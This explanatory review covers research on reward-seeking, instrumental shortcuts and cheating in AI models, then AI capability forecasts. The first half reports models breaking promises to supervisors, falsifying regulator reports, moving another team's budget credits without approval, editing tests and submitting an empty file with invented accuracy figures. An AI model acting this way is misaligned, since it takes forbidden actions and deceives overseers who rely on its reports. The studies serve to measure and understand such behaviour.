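*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 grew during reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a program that runs tests on its code. The study, by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested four checkpoints from a run that aimed to increase capabilities and included no safety training.

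Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developers. Researchers could state in a prompt that the grader rewards something the developers don't want, but a capable model might disbelieve the claim or recognise the test.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, to change what the model believed. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If a model follows the grader, its two copies should behave differently.

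The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. If they had said only that the grader liked a certain style of code, a model might have adopted that style because it assumed users would like it too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership wanted it too.

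In the main honesty test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool that it needs to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

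The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed most when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then kept its promise about nine times in ten. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints more strongly favored the grader's preferred style over the one called for by users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints weren't just learning better from all the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the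 other two.

A simpler measure showed little change. On a separate set of tests, two checkpoints from the run reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The contrastive method may detect something that these counts miss, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. But the claim that reward-seeking grew depends on that method and on a single training run. The run also included no safety training, so the results describe what reinforcement learning did to o3 before OpenAI tried to correct its behaviour.

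Reward-seeking differs from the behaviour that InstrumentalEval tests, because a model may seek its grader's approval either as an end in itself or as a way to avoid modification and gain influence later. Only the second motive is instrumental, and the contrastive method can't distinguish the two. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests whenever it sees them. This model is hacking its reward, but it may do so without reasoning about the grader.

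The results for o3 and Olmo 3 are therefore compatible. A model could become more sensitive to its grader while giving fewer answers about escaping shutdown. It might even give fewer because it has learned to recognise a safety test, although Alparslan and colleagues did not look for this in Olmo 3.

### Finished models and the situations that tempt them

He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval to find out whether models trained by direct reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more often than models trained by RLHF. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the reinforcement learning method, because a reasoning model and an older chat model usually also differ in pretraining data, safety training and developer.

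Comparisons of finished models are more useful for showing which situations lead to instrumental behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) had ten models carry out seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to exceed its budget, and the model could take credits from another team without the required approval. Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total.

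The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows how those cases divide among the conditions.

| Condition | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The model is told that it is being monitored | 6 |
| The rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential language | 3 |
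| The shortcut is permitted and useful | 17 |
| The shortcut is permitted but useless | 1 |
| The official route is blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route, so that a model could finish only by taking the forbidden shortcut, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Urgent language had almost no effect. The best evidence that the behaviour was instrumental is that, when shortcuts were permitted, models took useful ones more often than useless ones, which they almost never took. About a fifth of the 86 cases occurred where the rules permitted the shortcut, so the total overstates how often models broke the rules.

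In most cases, the models seem to have been trying to finish an assigned task rather than carrying out a plan of their own. In 74 of the 83 cases where the record clearly supported the label, the model tried the official route first. In the budget task, when GLM-5.1 ran out of official options, it moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 instead reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

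Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 runs (66.3%) in which a model took the shortcut. They took it in about 17% of their runs, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The difference is 14.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 28 points after accounting for the small number of tasks and models. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to have shown a general difference between model families.

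Both Gemini models come from Google, so these results can't separate the effects of its reinforcement learning from those of its data or safety training. In a small follow-up, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy cut this to four, and so did an approved way to report the problem. The tendency is unlikely to be a fixed result of the training method, since a reminder reduced it so much.

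### How far a prompt can move the rate

Instructions can affect models' answers about what they would do even more. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, a short instruction added to each InstrumentalEval prompt either encouraged a Qwen3 model to protect its ability to finish the task or told it to be transparent and accept human control. The table shows the share of instrumental answers under each instruction.

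| Qwen3 model | Encouraging instruction | Discouraging instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B, base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B, instruction-tuned | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B, reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The 79-point gap for the larger instruction-tuned model is the difference between its results under two opposite instructions. The experiment didn't test the prompts without an added instruction, so it doesn't show how much either instruction changed the model's usual behaviour.

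Base models gave instrumental answers at least 60% of the time under the encouraging instruction. Pretraining alone is enough for a model to write such answers when prompted to, as we would expect from a system that imitates text. Post-training mostly made the models follow the instruction more closely, whether it encouraged or discouraged instrumental answers. The reasoning models showed no consistent increase over the instruction-tuned ones. With only 76 prompts, the difference between 2.8% and 4.2% is a single answer.

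These rates aren't comparable with Olmo 3's, because a different model judged the answers and the prompts contained added instructions. But adding a sentence or two to the prompt changed the Qwen3 models' answers far more than all of Olmo 3's post-training changed Olmo 3's answers. Rates from a test like this are informative about training only if every model gets exactly the same prompt.

### Cheating as related evidence

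Cheating on a task is a form of reward hacking. It is relevant here because a model that cheats puts its score ahead of what people wanted, even if it doesn't seek resources or resist shutdown. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
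|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are also among the most capable models available, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. The results don't show why cheating rates differ, because each company combines its own reinforcement learning with its own safety training.

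A company's record on cheating can change quickly, or at least appear to. Højmark and colleagues note that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. Less than six months later, another OpenAI model had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. Differences between the tests may explain some of the contrast. But if much of it is real, a company can greatly reduce cheating from one model to the next, probably by changing its post-training.

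A model that rarely cheats on one test may still cheat on others. Britain's AI Security Institute found attempts to cheat in every frontier model it tested on cybersecurity tasks, The Decoder reports. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules but made exceptions for itself. None of the prompts specifically asked for cheating. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some cases.

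### Comparisons that start from the same model

The effect of post-training is easier to judge when two models share their pretraining. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek post-trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning, but trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 exploited flaws in the tasks 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time.

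In one task, the models had to prepare data, train a small machine-learning model and report how accurate it was. R1-Zero read the program that would check its work and saw that the program never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty file, along with plausible but invented accuracy figures.

This is good evidence that post-training matters, because pretraining can't explain the gap. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning in particular caused it. The two models' post-training differed in every stage, and R1-Zero had no fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Heavy reinforcement learning may have encouraged the exploits, or R1-Zero may have used them because no such fine-tuning discouraged it.

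Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues applied their contrastive method to versions of each model from before and after this training, using a choice between two ways of writing a list in code. The average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

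The added reinforcement learning very probably caused the difference here, since each model was compared before and after it. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had changed more than one habit. But Redwood's tasks rewarded cheating, and the results don't show that ordinary tasks with reliable checks would have the same effect. The starting model also mattered, since similar training changed gpt-oss-120b about four times as much as Kimi K2.5.

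Safety training may hide some of these effects in finished models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero on Thaman's standard tasks, but models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that post-training suppresses exploits only while the model can still find an honest solution. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found something similar when they blocked the official route. Models from different companies that look equally well behaved on easy tasks could therefore still behave differently on tasks they can't finish honestly.

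None of these experiments varied the length of the reinforcement learning tasks, although the argument for instrumental pressure depends on task length. A developer could test that argument by training one copy of a base model on short mathematics problems and another on projects lasting hundreds of steps, then giving both the same safety training. Both copies would then face situations like the budget task, where more resources would help but the rules forbid taking them. Testing the copies before the safety training as well would show whether that training had removed a difference or there had never been one.

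## Forecasts that assume a common path, and how they have fared

If AI systems follow a common path, forecasters should be able to use older models to predict how newer ones will perform, even when training methods change. They have published enough predictions since early 2025 to test this. Some predicted how reasoning models would perform using methods fitted almost entirely to older models.

### What each method takes for granted

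The simplest forecasting method is to extend one trend line, for example by assuming that METR's time horizon will keep doubling every seven months. This requires no theory of why AI improves, but it works only if chips, data and methods together keep producing progress at the same rate. If a new training regime changed that rate, the forecast would fail, and the forecaster could not at first tell the change from noise because only a few points would be off the trend.

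Forecasters can also predict a single benchmark from a general index. One rule of thumb equates five points on the ECI with one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. This works only while the index and the benchmark keep rising together. If a new training regime improved mathematics far more than agentic work, the index could rise by ten points without the horizon growing fourfold, and the forecast would be wrong even if the forecaster had predicted the index perfectly.

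Some forecasters model the inputs to AI research, such as computing power and research labour. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, combines chips and algorithms into "effective compute". A company that triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms has nine times as much effective compute. The group's model estimates how much an "automated coder" would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Thomas Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February 2026, has eight parameters and puts the near-total automation of AI research in about 2032. These models would fail if a new training regime changed how much ability a given amount of effective compute produces.

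Expert surveys make no explicit assumption about the path. Respondents can allow for a new method as soon as they hear of it, which isn't possible with a fitted curve. But many respondents look at the same charts, so they may make similar errors, which averaging more answers wouldn't remove.

### One year on from a 12-hour horizon

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. With a doubling time of d months, the horizon m months later would be:

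horizon = 12 × 2^(m/d)

The table shows the result after a year for each of four doubling-time estimates. The two middle estimates come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025).

| Models behind the estimate | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| All models since 2019 | 7 months | 39 hours |
| Models from 2024 | 185 days | 47 hours |
| Models from January to August 2025 | 135 days | 78 hours |
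| Recent models, as estimated in early 2026 | 3.5 months | 129 hours |

The answers differ mainly because analysts included different models. Analysts who include everything since 2019 are treating reasoning models as part of the same trend as GPT-2. If they leave out the older models, they are assuming that reasoning models improve at their own pace and that this pace will last. The choice matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. After two years, a seven-month doubling time gives 129 hours and a 3.5-month doubling time gives about 1,390, or roughly eight months of full-time work.

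The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the horizon doubles every seven months, it could be anywhere from 17 to 217 hours after a year.

### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly, from either a model's release date or its training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. One measure was the first principal component of scores on many benchmarks, and another was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers.

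Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on past data by sorting 38 models into four groups by release date. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The most accurate method used release date to predict the first component, then used that component to predict the benchmark score, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Replacing the component with the Chatbot Arena rating gave an error of 9.5 points, and predicting the score directly from release date gave 12.5. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these results provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

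They used the Chatbot Arena method for their real forecasts, because nearly every leading model had a rating. It assumes that the best rating rises in a straight line over time, and that a model's rating determines its benchmark score through an S-shaped curve:

rating = a × date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × rating + d))

AI Digest surveyed people on similar questions about the same year, and 421 took part, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's work gets 1.

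| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Same, after OpenAI's o3 | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

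In the table, Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for coding and cybersecurity are for models running in the best available software. Their forecasts for models in a simple set-up were lower, at 54% for coding and 55% for cybersecurity. For RE-Bench, they had results only from simple set-ups, and they warned that their forecast might be too low.

Pimpale and colleagues fitted their method almost entirely to models from before the switch to reasoning, and said that the new methods might make progress faster than they predicted. Two of their three forecasts were too low, but the coding forecast was too high. If the new methods had sped up every skill equally, all three should have been too low.

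The coding benchmark may explain part of that miss. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions are flawed, and the models it ran solved only 87% of the problems between them. For either forecast to be right, a single model would have had to solve about as many problems as all of those models combined.

The forecasting error on cybersecurity is harder to explain. Survey respondents were wrong partly because many expected companies not to publish high scores that would make their models look dangerous. The formula did not include any adjustment for unpublished scores, yet its forecast was still 16 points too low. Either cybersecurity ability improved faster than general ability, or developers got better at building software around the models for these tasks.

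People's forecasts for RE-Bench were much more accurate than the formula's. People knew about reasoning models, and some of those with the highest forecasts argued that tasks with fast feedback would suit these models. The formula could not use that information. The respondents were not typical, since half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, but that half was no more accurate than the rest.

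### Forecasts of the time horizon

METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, underestimated later progress. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. At the original rate, the horizon in February 2026 would have been 2 hours 8 minutes when projected from GPT-4, or 2 hours 40 minutes from o1. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval was about twice the higher forecast.

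Predictions of a sudden break from the trend also fared poorly. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps.

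Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year-end. After Opus 4.6 came out, she guessed in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours. To reach that, the horizon would have to double about every 3.3 months from February, so in effect she switched from a pace near the long-run trend to the recent one. METR may never be able to score either forecast, because the longest task in its suite takes about 30 hours.

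In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

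Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months amounts to doubling almost exactly every seven months. The median expert, forecasting more than a year after reasoning models arrived, therefore expected the same growth as METR's oldest trend. The experts expected slower growth over the longer term, giving about even odds of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. Doubling every seven months would reach that horizon in September 2027.

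By contrast, a forecast based on a general index was too high. Before METR tested Mythos Preview, Todd used the model's score on Anthropic's capability index to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours, roughly twice what METR then measured. By the five-point rule, that error is like misjudging the model's general ability by five points on the ECI.

### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026, more data had raised the figure to about 75%.

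The average depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Any average also hides large differences between measures. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Using a single pace for all of these measures assumes the common path that the forecasts are supposed to test.

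The time-horizon forecast is hard to score because the published graph contained an error. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the forecast's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve. Readers could judge only the curve, and in the discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter read it as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes.

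Members of the AI Futures Project did well in the AI Digest survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 and Thomas Larsen 16th, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Vollmer did worst on the SWE-bench Verified question, and Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo did worst on the RE-Bench question. Each had expected faster progress on his worst question than occurred.

The group has since changed its dates several times. In December 2025, it moved them back by about three years and forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Kokotajlo said his own forecast had been later than 2027 even when the scenario came out. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cut the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo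 moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) gives Kokotajlo's earlier probability of such an acceleration as about 4%.

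These dates refer to different milestones, so they don't form a single series. Still, changing the assumed doubling time by a month or so moved one date by more than a year, and a single report on one company moved another date by about three years. If the total speed-up was only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI could not have contributed a factor of 1.7. The forecast also depends on the acceleration continuing, and it might not continue if it came from a one-time gain from reinforcement learning.

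### Naam's figures from inside the companies

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argued in November 2026 that all such forecasts rely on tasks that are much tidier than real work. Using data on the work AI agents do for staff at two AI companies, he found that they could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, and those from the original *AI 2027* curve were more than 100 times as long. The slow growth he found at OpenAI between June and October was also measured at 80% success.

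OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula needs only two such points for each month. Taking the middle of each range as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours gives these horizons:

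| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's, but his conclusion that growth was slow depends on that threshold. At 50% success, the horizon grew faster than METR's original trend. The 50% figures are also closer to the data, since the published ranges start at two hours and the 80% horizons are far below that. The two thresholds give different growth rates because success depended less on a task's length in October than in March. Agents had improved greatly at long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones.

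The 80% horizon nevertheless grew more slowly than expected from a general index. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT. By the five-point rule, the horizon should have grown almost fourfold between March and October, but in the rough calculation it grew about 1.3-fold.

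The gap in level looks smaller when the comparison uses measured horizons. In April 2026, the best 80% horizon on METR's suite was 1.5 hours, about seven times the March figure for work at OpenAI. At 50% success, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about six hours, also about seven times the corresponding figure for work at OpenAI. Naam accepts that a gap of up to tenfold was expected. His 33-fold figure compares real work with a horizon estimated from an index, and Todd's index-based estimate was twice METR's measurement.

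The companies' internal data also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in this choice may explain part of the improvement. The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If the tasks were split evenly between these two kinds, the overall success rate would be 52%. If the coding share then rose to four-fifths, the rate would fall to 36% without any change in ability.

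METR had already answered part of Naam's objection in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains that a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who knows the project less time. METR also expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. These points explain why the horizon for real work might be much shorter, but not why it should grow more slowly.

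The AI Futures Project was also relying less on time horizons before Naam wrote. In August, Lifland and colleagues described "huge weaknesses" in using them, including that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also considered revenue. But their November forecast relied heavily on METR's findings about Anthropic, which came partly from a benchmark index, so Naam's objection still applies to part of that forecast.

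In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. His estimate has the same weakness as other models of inputs, because a new training method could change the strength of the feedback.

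### A test across training regimes

Most of these forecasts can't show whether two training regimes share a path, because forecasters mixed data from both or adjusted the forecasts as results came in. In a better test, a forecaster would fit a method to models from one regime and use it to predict how models from another will perform. The forecaster would publish the prediction, benchmarks, testing conditions and margin of error before anyone had the results.

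Pimpale and colleagues unintentionally did much of this. Their forecasts, published in February 2025, were based almost entirely on models from the older regime, and the actual results then came from reasoning models. Ruan and colleagues' prediction of GPT-4's scores was not a test of this kind because it involved no reasoning models.

But the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues assume both that general ability will rise at a steady pace and that a given level of ability will always bring the same benchmark scores. When a forecast fails, it isn't clear which assumption was wrong. Researchers could separate them by putting the reasoning models' actual ratings into the old formula. For example, the formula might predict that a model with a rating of 1,400 will score 60% on coding and 50% on cybersecurity. If a reasoning model with that rating had those scores, it would share a profile of abilities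 with earlier models, even if it had arrived a year earlier than forecast. If it scored 75% and 30% instead, its profile would be different from theirs.

A fixed set of varied tasks would suit this purpose better than Chatbot Arena ratings, which depend on which other models are in the comparison and on what users happen to like. Forecasters could fit a formula to today's reasoning models and publish it now, but they would also have to say in advance what would count as a new regime. Otherwise they could blame any failure on a change in training methods.
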